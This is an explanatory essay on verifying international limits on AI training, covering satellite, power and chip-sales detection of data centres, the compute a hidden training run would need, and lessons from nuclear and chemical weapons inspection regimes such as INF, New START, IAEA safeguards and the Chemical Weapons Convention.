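Analysts recognise a data centre mainly by its cooling equipment, which usually stands outside or on the roof. They also look for rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. A large building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The signs vary by country. In China and the United Arab Emirates, for example, the substation may be indoors.

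Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its power from its cooling equipment. At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated that they could remove about 210 megawatts (MW) of heat. A permit for the building gave almost exactly the same capacity. Estimates are usually less exact. Epoch AI expects its estimates of a site's power supply for computing to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. It once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated the building's power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

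Epoch AI then infers the number of chips by dividing the site's power by what each chip and its supporting equipment need, often guessing the type of chip from what the owner is known to have bought. It gives the result in H100-equivalents, each equal to the top speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that having to infer the chips made satellite images of limited use for tracking computing power. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the images can't show chips but considers them good enough for rough estimates of capacity and for checking what companies say. Its studies of sites in Ajman and Memphis found that announcements didn't always match what was happening at the sites.

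Infrared images may show whether a data centre is in use. *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, a sales page from the thermal-imaging company SatVu, claims that heat seen from orbit shows when a site starts running, often days or weeks before any announcement. If the claim is right, this would help to catch a host that declared a working data centre as unfinished. Heat alone can't show what the chips are computing.

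In November 2025 Epoch AI's database of data centres found this way covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. By 2026 it covered 96 data centres and an estimated 45 percent of capacity, with a range from 30 to 78 percent. The rest may be uncounted rather than hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States. It says that many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount.

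These results also depend on published information. Epoch AI often starts from news reports and company announcements, and it checks its estimates against permits that local governments publish. American law makes many of those permits public, but a more secretive host could withhold them without interfering with satellites or concealing buildings. Results for American sites are therefore a poor guide to how well sites could be found and measured in a country that publishes little.

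*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs tall cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. A site a tenth as large can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one a hundredth as large fits in a 12-metre container with an ordinary air-conditioning unit.

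The 10 MW figure comes from a single test, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Recognising data centres in a sample of pictures is also easier than finding an unknown one in a country. The authors acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better, and that a host trying to hide a data centre will make detection harder. It could put the site underground or, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, pump the heat into a large body of water. Koopmanschap and Barten think no one can rule out hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal.

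### Power, sales and informants

Electricity records might reveal a data centre in a building that looks ordinary from above. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, whereas a data centre's load stays high and steady. The total electricity used also gives a rough estimate of how many operations the chips could have performed. But some factories and cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern of use, and the US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low because it misses many in China. A 100-kilowatt data centre would be one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

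A verifier needs the host's permission or a spy to get the electricity records. The host can also avoid the public grid by generating power on the site or by putting the data centre inside a power station.

Sales records can be checked without the host's help because the seller has them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, so a few governments and firms can learn a lot about what a host has bought. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. They expect that further work could trace much of the remainder and leave about a million unaccounted for. That would limit the largest hidden cluster to roughly a million chips, which is still enough to fill more than 60 sites with 16,000 chips each. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal which building they are in.

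Smuggling makes sales records less reliable. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, describes Chinese dealers who buy through foreign shell companies and relabel shipments as tea or toys. It also found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, may have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia. Researchers can estimate the scale of smuggling by adding up either the chips that leave legitimate channels or the chips that dealers resell, but both estimates rely on indictments and press reports. The host can also make its own chips, which never appear in foreign companies' sales records.

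Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading a single training run over several sites, each of which could be too small to notice. But sales records are not enough to track chips. Someone also has to establish where the existing chips are and monitor them, through inspections or devices on the chips, and most hosts would have a say in that.

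People and computer networks are the only outside sources that could reveal what a model is for. An engineer knows what the team is training, and an intruder who can read the team's files can find out. There is some evidence that intruders get in. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes research whose authors learned of an attack on a leading American company's AI data centre in which someone stole intellectual property. Lohn (2026) says in *Andrew Lohn Testimony* that China treats hacking as one of many ways to acquire American technology, along with buying information from data vendors.

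Still, no government can count on having a source in the right place. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many US national security officials when it produced a model that matched American ones at what seemed a much lower cost (The Washington Times, 2025). A host can make leaks less likely by keeping its project small and watching its staff. It can also improve its computer security, which developers already have good reason to do because criminals and other states might steal their models. An agreement could not sensibly require developers to leave their networks open to foreign intelligence.

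### Could an outsider find 16,000 chips?

A secret site with 16,000 chips of the H100 generation, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would perform 6.4 × 10¹⁸ per second in total. It would need about 181 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, ten times the 2024 frontier figure given earlier. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site would draw about 22 MW.

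Going by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, an outsider could probably find the site if the host did nothing to hide it, because it is twice the size at which they think detection becomes unreliable. But it is well below the 50 to 100 MW at which the Federation of American Scientists considers sites easier to identify, so finding it would take a systematic search. To avoid detection, the host could split the chips among four linked buildings drawing 5.6 MW each, with some loss of efficiency.

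Newer hardware makes the site smaller. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 0.8 kilowatts of power for computing per H100-equivalent. Cooling and other losses add 20 to 40 percent. Most developers of leading models now train with 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI, and at that precision an H100 has a top speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, the same 181-day run needs about 8,100 H100-equivalents and 8 to 9 MW. At 30 percent, it needs 10 to 12 MW. The run previously took 22 MW, and it is now at the limit of what satellites can reliably find.

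The next table applies the same arithmetic, at 40 percent, to different limits on the size of a training run. The last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions and assumes that the host hides nothing.

| Limit on one training run (operations) | H100-equivalents needed to reach it in 181 days | Power | What a satellite would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 81 | about 0.1 MW | A container with ordinary air conditioning |
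| 10²⁵ | 810 | about 0.9 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital |
| 10²⁶ | 8,100 | 8 to 9 MW | Possibly cooling towers on an oddly small building |
| 10²⁷ | 81,000 | 80 to 90 MW | A large and distinctive industrial site |

A cheat willing to spend a year on training could make each of these sites half as large. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for an AI agreement. Four of them set a firm limit on training, one at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. Satellites would help enforce the highest limit but would be close to useless for the lowest. As algorithms improve, the limit would need to fall, because developers could reach a dangerous level of ability with fewer operations.

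Knowing what the chips are doing is harder than finding them. From above, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one training a permitted model or answering customers' questions. Even detailed power measurements may not distinguish these uses, and Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify a chip's activity from them if a capable state was trying to mislead the observer.

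A cheat may not need a secret site. The Abilene site has about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. If all of them worked on one model at 40 percent of their top speed, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in about a day and a half. Anyone can find Abilene on a satellite image, but its owner could fit such a run between two legitimate jobs. It can also be hard to tell from outside who uses a site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the Omaha site's capacity at 237 MW and 199,000 H100-equivalents, but can only list Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user.

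Daley points out that discovering a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model gives the other side information but no warning. At a secret site, 181 days might be long enough for someone to notice the heat, obtain more pictures and confront the host. At a site like Abilene, the run could be over before the next satellite image.

Governments would still have to decide how large a hidden run they would accept, as they did with underground tests. Daley expects opponents of an agreement to present every conceivable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it. Current evidence would give them a strong case against relying on outside monitoring to enforce a low limit, but a much weaker one if the aim is to stop a state from secretly building a site the size of Abilene. For sites in between, outside evidence is mostly useful for deciding where to look. *Verifying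 International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite images and public reports with inspections of suspect sites, and those inspections need the host's permission.

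## Nuclear inspections that hosts agreed to

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on a class of missiles that satellites track poorly because trucks can move them. The resulting INF Treaty opened more of each country's territory to the other than any earlier nuclear agreement, but much less than the United States had first asked for.

*On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), the official American history, reports that American governments had proposed inspections on Soviet soil for more than 30 years. In March 1987 Washington proposed an unusually demanding version. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* reports that inspectors could go to a suspect site at short notice and the host would have no right to refuse.

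The same rules would have applied in the United States. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that officials privately spoke of 200 Soviet inspectors at six to 14 American missile facilities. Secretary of State George Shultz said it was easy to talk about verification, but "when it comes home to roost, it is a different matter". Senator Pete Wilson of California, a former mayor of San Diego, which had many defence plants, expected "one hellish problem" but thought the country could solve it.

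Some of the people behind the demand may not have wanted a treaty. According to an admiring account of the American negotiators in The Foreign Service Journal (2012), parts of the Reagan administration argued for "anywhere, anytime" inspections because they were unrealistic, though such motives are hard to prove. The demand was safe to make only while Moscow was certain to refuse it, and by 1987 a refusal was no longer certain. The Soviet Union had accepted intrusive inspections in principle in October 1986. The National Security Archive (2019), which published papers from both governments, found that most of the 1987 proposals for going even further came from the Soviet side.

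In August the United States cut its own plan back, which Time called an extraordinary turnaround for Reagan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*, State Department spokeswoman Phyllis Oakley explained that the two sides had since agreed to eliminate all the missiles instead of keeping 100 warheads each, which left less opportunity to cheat. This is partly right, because if the limit is zero, a single missile in the wrong place is a violation and nobody has to count the rest. But a total ban doesn't make it any easier to find a missile in an undeclared shed, which was the purpose of inspections on demand. The trouble at home must have influenced the decision as well. The official message on the treaty, available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, describes the short-notice inspections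 as designed to protect American and allied forces not covered by the treaty, along with sensitive intelligence and defence sites.

### Lists, quotas and one factory gate

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other lists of their missiles, launchers and bases, with coordinates and site diagrams. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987) lists 826 intermediate-range and 926 shorter-range Soviet missiles, and 689 and 170 American ones. To check the lists, American inspectors could visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet inspectors could visit 31 in the United States and Western Europe. Neither side could demand entry to a site that wasn't listed.

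After this first round, each side had a quota of short-notice visits: 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five, and ten a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Inspectors could not use these visits to enter missile factories. Instead, the treaty let each side station permanent monitors at one plant, the Americans at Votkinsk and the Soviets at Magna, Utah. The Soviet post was less useful because Magna had only made rocket motors for a missile that the treaty abolished, while Votkinsk still assembled missiles. The treaty allowed a country with no suitable working plant to offer a former one.

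According to the Federation of American Scientists' *First American Inspections*, the inspecting side gave 16 hours' notice that a team was coming but did not name the destination. The team leader named the site after landing. The host then had one hour to stop treaty missiles from leaving the site and nine hours to get the team there. The team of up to ten people had 24 hours to inspect the site, or up to 32 if the host agreed.

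According to the inspection protocol, published by the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors could enter any building, vehicle or container big enough to hold a treaty missile, one of its stages or its launch equipment. They could only measure smaller ones from outside. This protected many secrets, because filing cabinets and guidance computers are much smaller than missiles. Only the host could take photographs, which it did at the inspectors' request with the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print.

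Hosts were more relaxed about inspections of missiles they were about to destroy. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie, who headed the American inspection agency, describes taking a team to the first Soviet elimination, at Kapustin Yar in August 1988. He reported that his inspectors had complete access to the missiles. By May 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

### Telling a banned missile from a permitted one

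The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had similar first stages, and both travelled in closed canisters. The Americans therefore had to make sure that a canister declared to hold an SS-25 did not hold an SS-20. The Soviets had to allow this check without exposing the design of the SS-25, which they still relied on.

At the Votkinsk gate, inspectors used the X-ray scanner that the two governments had argued about in 1990. They needed to image only the second stage, because it differed in size between the two missiles. The protocol also let inspectors have a canister opened eight times a year to measure the stages while the missile stayed inside.

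At former SS-20 bases that now housed SS-25s, inspectors used a neutron detector to tell the two missiles apart. Plutonium gives off neutrons on its own, and many pass through the wall of a missile canister. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so the pattern of neutron counts around each missile was different. Inspectors took readings at agreed points outside the canister and compared them with readings from known missiles.

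The neutron detector protected the warhead's design because it gave only a neutron count at each point. A gamma-ray detector sorts radiation by energy, which a specialist can use to learn what materials a warhead contains and something about how they are arranged. A cheater could have tried to absorb some of the neutrons with plastic or water, but imitating an SS-25 would have required the right count at every point.

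Inspectors had no right to enter SS-25 bases that had never held SS-20s. Instead, for up to three years, the treaty allowed the United States to make six requests a year for the Soviet Union to open the roofs of the launcher shelters at one base. The crews had six hours to drive the missiles into the open, and they had to leave them there until 12 hours after the request so that satellites could photograph them.

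### Counting warheads under covers

Before New START, the American-Russian treaty of 2010, arms control treaties limited warheads indirectly. Negotiators assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, usually the most it could carry, and multiplied that by the number of missiles. *Deter and Downsize* (Anderson and McDonald, 2017) explains that either side would have found a direct count hard to accept during the Cold War. Under START I, signed in 1991, inspectors could look inside an opened missile, but only to confirm that it carried no more warheads than the number assigned to its type. By 2010, both countries had decades of practice at hosting inspectors. In New START, they agreed to limit the warheads actually loaded and to let inspectors count them on individual missiles.

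A visit to a missile base under the New START protocol went as follows:

1. Every six months the two governments exchanged figures on their missiles, launchers and bombers. Each missile had its own identification number, and notices in between reported changes.
2. At least 32 hours before landing, the inspecting side announced that a team was on its way. It did not say which base it would visit.
3. The team arrived at an agreed airport, where escorts from the host country met it and checked its equipment.
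4. The team leader named the base in writing.
5. The host then had to keep the missiles and launchers at that base from leaving.
6. At the base, the host stated how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors picked one missile. The crew opened its front section, with covers over the warheads, and the inspectors counted the shapes. If the host said that an object was not a warhead, they could check it with a radiation detector.
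7. Both sides signed a report.

The covers hid each warhead's shape and surface but not the number of warheads, which was all the treaty limited. The host could choose its own covers, provided they didn't prevent an accurate count.

Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were for bases with deployed weapons, like the visit described here, and eight were for other sites, such as places where missiles were stored or had been converted or eliminated. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. At 18 a year each, they could have made 324 in nine full years, so both must have used nearly all of their inspections. The visits never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

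Ten visits a year could catch extensive cheating but would probably miss a small amount. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on 30 of its 300 missiles. If all ten visits went to missile bases and each team picked a missile at random, the chance of finding at least one violation would be about 65 percent. With extra warheads on only three missiles, it would be about 10 percent. A few extra warheads would hardly matter, though, because each side may deploy 1,550.

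The larger omission was that New START did not limit warheads in storage or require either side to disclose anything about them. Podvig (2023) argues in *Menzingen Verification Experiment*, a report for UNIDIR, that the two governments knowingly accepted this because they considered the treaty worth having anyway. Both kept warheads that they could load onto their missiles if the agreement collapsed.

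### Safeguards and the agreed measuring points

Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspections by the IAEA. The agency published the model for its standard agreements in 1972 as INFCIRC/153. The host declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each plant. The agency then selects "strategic points" in each plant where inspectors can measure the material or watch its movement. On routine inspections, they may go only to those points and to the plant's records. Between visits, seals and cameras maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is.

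The model agreement also caps the amount of inspection. For a plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 percent, the formula is:

maximum inspector-days per year = 30 × √E

E is the plant's stock or its yearly throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. Enriched uranium counts as its weight in kilograms times the square of its enrichment, so material closer to bomb grade counts for more. If E is 400, the cap is 600 inspector-days, and if E is 1,600, it is 1,200. Four times as much material allows only twice as much inspection, which limits the burden on operators of big plants but leaves inspectors less time for each kilogram. The cap for such a plant never falls below 450 inspector-days, while the cap for a reactor is 50.

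The Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997, widened access after the agency missed Iraq's undeclared weapons programme. The table compares the two model texts.

| | Standard agreement | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Where inspectors may go | Strategic points at declared plants, for routine inspections | Any place on a nuclear site, and other declared locations such as uranium mines. Elsewhere, they may go to a particular spot to take environmental samples |
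| Notice | 24 hours for plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, a week for most others. Some visits may come unannounced | 24 hours, or two hours for another part of a site that inspectors are already visiting. In exceptional cases, less than two |
| Choice of inspectors | The host has 30 days to say whether it accepts a name | The host has three months to object, and silence counts as acceptance |
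| What the host may protect | Sensitive design documents, which it can require the agency to read on the host's premises | Commercial secrets, safety and security arrangements, and information that could help someone else build a weapon |

The last entry in the table refers to managed access, rules that let a host cover equipment, change an inspector's route or close off an area, as long as the inspector can still answer the question that prompted the visit. Brazil's panels at Resende were a disputed example under the standard agreement. Under the Additional Protocol, the host's restrictions must not stop the agency from getting credible assurance that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. At an enrichment plant, for example, the operator could cover the centrifuges while an inspector wiped a cloth over nearby surfaces. A laboratory can tell from particles on the cloth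 how far the uranium has been enriched, without learning how the centrifuges work.

The host keeps other protections under the Additional Protocol. The agency may not visit "mechanistically or systematically", and it normally has to give the host a chance to explain before it seeks access to resolve a question about a site. If a host can't admit inspectors to a location outside its declared sites, it may offer a neighbouring one or satisfy them by some other means. The United States went further in its own version, which excludes any access that would expose activities of direct national security significance. As a nuclear-weapon state, it didn't have to accept the protocol at all, but in March 1987 its negotiators had hoped to deny the Soviet Union such an exclusion.

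### Proving that a bunker is empty

Counting stored warheads is harder than counting deployed ones because hosts want to hide how many warheads they have in storage as well as what those warheads look like. When the United States and Russia discussed a freeze on all their warheads in 2020, Russia called the American verification proposals unacceptably intrusive. Podvig proposes instead that hosts move shorter-range weapons away from the bases of the aircraft and missiles that would carry them, and let inspectors confirm that the storage sites at those bases are empty. Inspectors can't learn a warhead's design from an empty site, and they don't need to know how many weapons the host has elsewhere.

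UNIDIR tested this on 8 March 2023 at a former air defence site near Menzingen in Switzerland. The Swiss armed forces provided the site and acted as hosts, and researchers from Princeton University and the Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory helped with the measurements. The organisers wrote a model inspection protocol that borrowed procedures from New START and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and they obtained satellite images of the site.

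The inspectors had to confirm that objects at the site that might have been weapons were not weapons. They used two kinds of radiation measurement. In one, the active method, an inspector puts a radiation source near a container and records how the contents affect the radiation. This helps because inspectors could miss a shielded uranium bomb if they measured only the radiation it emits. Highly enriched uranium emits few neutrons of its own, and a layer of lead can block much of its gamma radiation.

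Podvig reports that the exercise demonstrated the approach in practice and produced several ways to confirm that an object is not nuclear. This is good evidence that inspectors can carry out the procedure at a real military site in a day, but weaker evidence that they would catch a cheat. The Swiss hosts wanted the experiment to succeed, and they had no nuclear weapons to hide and no secret military work under way at the disused site. A Russian or American commander would have reasons to hurry the inspectors or refuse a measurement. Even a perfect result at one bunker would not show whether weapons were stored elsewhere. The United States keeps about 100 nuclear bombs at what are believed to be six European bases, and Russia has an estimated 1,800 shorter-range weapons. Both countries could return weapons to an empty site in a crisis, though satellites might detect the move.

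### The price in detection

Two former directors of the American inspection agency, writing in Defense One's *Don’t Let On-Site Inspections Go Extinct*, describe inspections as a rigorous sample that puts every banned item at risk of discovery. This is true only of items at places on the list. Suppose that the Soviet Union had kept banned missiles at some of its 130 listed sites, and that the Americans had used one year's 20 visits on sites chosen at random:

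| Where the banned missiles are | Chance that at least one visit goes to the right site |
|---|---|
| One listed site | 15 percent |
| Five listed sites | 57 percent |
| Ten listed sites | 82 percent |
| Any number of unlisted sites | 0 |

The quotas weakened verification only slightly, since a country that wanted enough missiles to matter would have had to spread them out or risk losing them all at once. The list weakened it more, and the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* admits that the treaty could not guarantee that no missile was hidden on Soviet territory.

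In March 1990 East Germany unexpectedly disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type that the treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy. Moscow said it had handed them over before signing the treaty and no longer owned them. American inspectors had been visiting Soviet bases in East Germany since 1988, but they had no right to inspect East German ones.

Inspections on demand might not have found those missiles either. Inspectors who may go anywhere still have to know where to look, and that usually takes a satellite picture or an informant. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a sceptical opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, argued that the treaty needed inspectors mainly for political reasons, because years of claims about Soviet cheating had convinced the public that inspections were essential. That understates the value of the neutron detector and the Votkinsk scanner, which provided information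 that no satellite could. But the argument is stronger for hidden missiles, which means that Washington gave up less in August 1987 than it seemed to.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the strongest verification systems, including the INF Treaty, New START and safeguards under the Additional Protocol. He finds repeated failures in the older safeguards, which missed several undeclared facilities. The strongest systems' record is encouraging, but it can't include undiscovered violations, and countries that accept the strictest inspections may be the least inclined to cheat. Inspectors also don't deserve all the credit. One violation Baker mentions is the development of a banned type of missile. If this is the cruise missile that the United States accused Russia of testing, intelligence agencies caught it, because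 the right to INF inspections had ended in 2001.

The same narrowing was much more dangerous for nuclear material than for missiles. A few hidden SS-20s would have been of limited use without trained crews, maintenance and test flights, all of which made discovery more likely, and they would have added little to the thousands of warheads each superpower already had. A single bomb, however, would transform the position of a country that had none. The IAEA considers roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium enough to make one, and that much would fit in the boot of a car. Under the standard agreement, inspectors had little chance of finding a secret plant that produced it.

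## Chemical inspections on demand and the consent of private owners

A secret chemical weapons plant can look much like a legitimate business, because some ingredients of nerve gas also go into pesticides, dyes and plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in April 1997, was therefore designed to let inspectors visit places the host had never declared, and each member consents to such visits in advance by joining. Article IX (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) lets any member request a challenge inspection at any place in another member's territory or under that member's control, and the other member must permit it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, sends the team.

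The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, calls the duty to accept challenge inspections unconditional. It contrasts the convention with the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, under which a state may refuse a challenge inspection. The United States had withdrawn a similar demand from the INF talks in 1987. The chemical negotiators could agree to this duty largely because they left the host a great deal to negotiate after the inspectors arrived.

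### From the request to the report

The accusing state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and 41-member Executive Council. The request must identify the state to be inspected, the point of entry (usually an airport), the size and type of the site, and the suspected violation. The accuser must also provide "all appropriate information" supporting its suspicion, but in the American view this doesn't include sensitive intelligence. The accuser can withhold the exact location until shortly before the host must be told.

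The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. To do so, it must find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the convention, by a three-quarters majority of all its members, which is 31 votes out of 41. The state that requested the inspection and the state to be inspected may not vote. If both have seats, the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of the other 39 members do not vote to stop it.

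Part X of the convention's verification annex (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*) sets the timetable for challenge inspections. The table gives the deadlines for a site that the host never declared, counted from the inspection team's arrival in the country.

| Time | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The host has received the request and the location |
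| 12 hours after | The host has begun to record the vehicles leaving the site |
| 24 hours after | The host has accepted the boundary that the accuser drew, or proposed another |
| 36 hours after | The host has brought the team to the boundary, where inspectors take over the watch on the exits |
| 108 hours after | The host has let the team inside |
| 84 hours after entry | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

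A host can have five days between learning of an inspection and admitting anyone. The inspectors then have 84 consecutive hours inside. But at most declared sites, the host must admit the team within 27 hours of its arrival.

An argument about the boundary can take up all 108 hours. According to the American commentary, these include 36 hours at the point of entry and on the way to the site, and another 72 once the team is there. The host may propose a different line as long as it encloses the whole area that the accuser asked for, and if the two sides can't agree, the host's line stands. The host must still give access to the area originally requested by the same deadline, so the main disadvantages for the accuser are the delay and the inspectors' greater distance from the buildings while they wait.

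During the delay, the inspectors may take samples of air, soil and waste water in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary, and point their instruments inward from there. They may also inspect departing vehicles, on terms they negotiate with the host. They may not search people or private passenger cars, which under the American commentary include small trucks and camper vans owned by individuals. Someone could drive out with documents or a few bottles of a chemical, but removing a production line or several tonnes of nerve agent unnoticed would be much harder.

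The team sends a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base. The host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection and may ask the OPCW to keep confidential information out of it. According to the commentary, the final report is due within 30 days of the inspection. The inspectors must describe what they found and how much access and cooperation they received, so other members will learn if a host closed off a building.

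The Executive Council reviews the report, but the United States maintains that the Council has no power to rule on whether the host broke the convention. Some developing countries had wanted an international body to decide, while the United States and others wanted each government to decide for itself. The Council can also consider whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and whether the accuser should pay some of the costs.

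### What the host can still keep back

Once the inspectors are inside, they and the host negotiate which rooms they may enter, which documents they may see, whom they may interview and whether they may take samples. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site commentary concludes that inspectors need the host's agreement for everything they do there. A challenge inspection of an undeclared site therefore gives inspectors weaker access rights than a routine visit. The rules for routine visits, in the same Web Site's *General Rules of Verification*, give inspectors a right of unimpeded access to the site, subject to any agreement about that plant, and let them choose what to inspect.

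Part X lists measures the host may take to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. It can also have inspectors pick a set number of buildings instead of seeing them all. If two of a site's 40 buildings are illegal workshops and the host lets inspectors choose ten, inspectors with no idea where to look have a 44 percent chance of choosing at least one workshop.

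The host can also limit the chemical analysis so that inspectors learn only whether a sample contains chemicals on the convention's lists or their breakdown products. This helps a company keep a recipe secret. But the convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not, and the limited test would miss an unlisted one. The Novichok nerve agents, one of which poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in 2018, were not listed until 2020.

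The accuser may send an observer with the team. The host may refuse the observer, but the final report must then record the refusal. If the host accepts the observer, it decides how far onto the site the observer may go.

In return for these protections, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has closed or covered is unrelated to the suspicion. It could, for example, lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It must not use the protections to hide a violation, but according to the commentary it doesn't have to explain why it needs them. If the host says that a locked room contains radar equipment and offers a look from the door, the inspectors have to decide how much weight to give what they see.

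British officials ran trial inspections at their own government's sites. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that they concluded no building was too sensitive for some form of access, provided that the staff prepared it carefully. They also found that inspectors grew suspicious and felt led when a host was too helpful. Because the sites held real secrets, the trials are good evidence that an honest host can let inspectors in and still protect itself. Like the Swiss exercise at Menzingen, they are weaker evidence about dishonest hosts.

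According to Gualtieri, Kellman and colleagues (1995), in *Advancing the Law of Weapons Control*, an expert group advising the IAEA recommended before the convention was in force that stronger nuclear safeguards draw on Part X, including its rules on managed access.

### Votes to stop and votes to start

A challenge inspection under the chemical convention goes ahead unless 31 of 41 Council members vote to stop it, which diplomats call a red-light system. The nuclear test-ban treaty has what they call a green-light system, in which an inspection goes ahead only if 30 of 51 Council members vote for it.

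The difference is greatest when many governments prefer not to take sides. Suppose a third of each council supports the accuser, a third supports the host, and a third abstains. On the test-ban council, the accuser would have 17 of the 30 votes it needs, so there would be no inspection. On the chemical council, the host would have about 14 of the 31 votes it needs to block the inspection, so it would go ahead.

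A host can block a chemical inspection only if 31 governments vote openly against it within 12 hours. A test-ban inspection is easier to block because it fails if 22 members vote against it, abstain or stay away. A country with many trading partners and allies might manage that without persuading anyone that the accusation is false. The American commentary says only that the chemical rule "could make it difficult to stop an inspection", even though the US government had wanted inspections to be automatic. Some developing countries feared abuse and wanted the Council to decide whether each challenge inspection should take place. The short deadline and high majority were the compromise between these positions.

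There is a case for making the test-ban vote harder for the accuser to win. A test-ban inspection can cover a much larger area and last for months, while a challenge inspection covers one site for a few days. The test-ban host could also protect its secrets through managed access, so it would have two chances to limit an inspection, first in the council and then at the site. A chemical host effectively has no chance to do so in the council, though it can still break its promise and refuse to admit inspectors.

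### Routine visits to chemical plants

Nearly all OPCW inspections are routine. For the organisation's first 25 years, many were at sites where governments stored or destroyed chemical weapons. The last declared stockpile had been destroyed by July 2023, and most inspections are now at ordinary chemical plants. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use, while Schedule 3 chemicals have large industrial markets. Plants that make large amounts of ordinary organic chemicals must also declare themselves, because some could switch to making weapons.

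In the years just before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections a year, or about one for every 20 of the roughly 5,000 sites it could have visited. It visits Schedule 1 facilities much more often, so other plants can wait far longer for an inspection. Of the 241 inspections, 169 were at plants that make unlisted organic chemicals.

Facilities that handle more dangerous chemicals get less warning of an inspection. The American government puts the time from notice to access at 39 hours for a Schedule 1 facility, 51 hours for a Schedule 2 plant and 123 hours for a Schedule 3 plant. The limit for a challenge inspection at an undeclared site is 120 hours, so a secret nerve gas factory could get almost as much warning as a Schedule 3 plant that legally makes industrial chemicals.

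A routine inspection also requires much less political courage from other governments, since nobody has accused the host of anything. Inspectors may interview plant staff in the presence of a host representative, who may object to questions as irrelevant. They can establish whether a declared plant is doing what its owner says, but challenge inspections were meant to find undeclared plants.

### A right that nobody has used

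Tucker reports that no member had requested a challenge inspection by August 2002, more than five years after the convention came into force. There is no public record of a request since. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, nevertheless calls the challenge inspection the most significant aspect of the convention.

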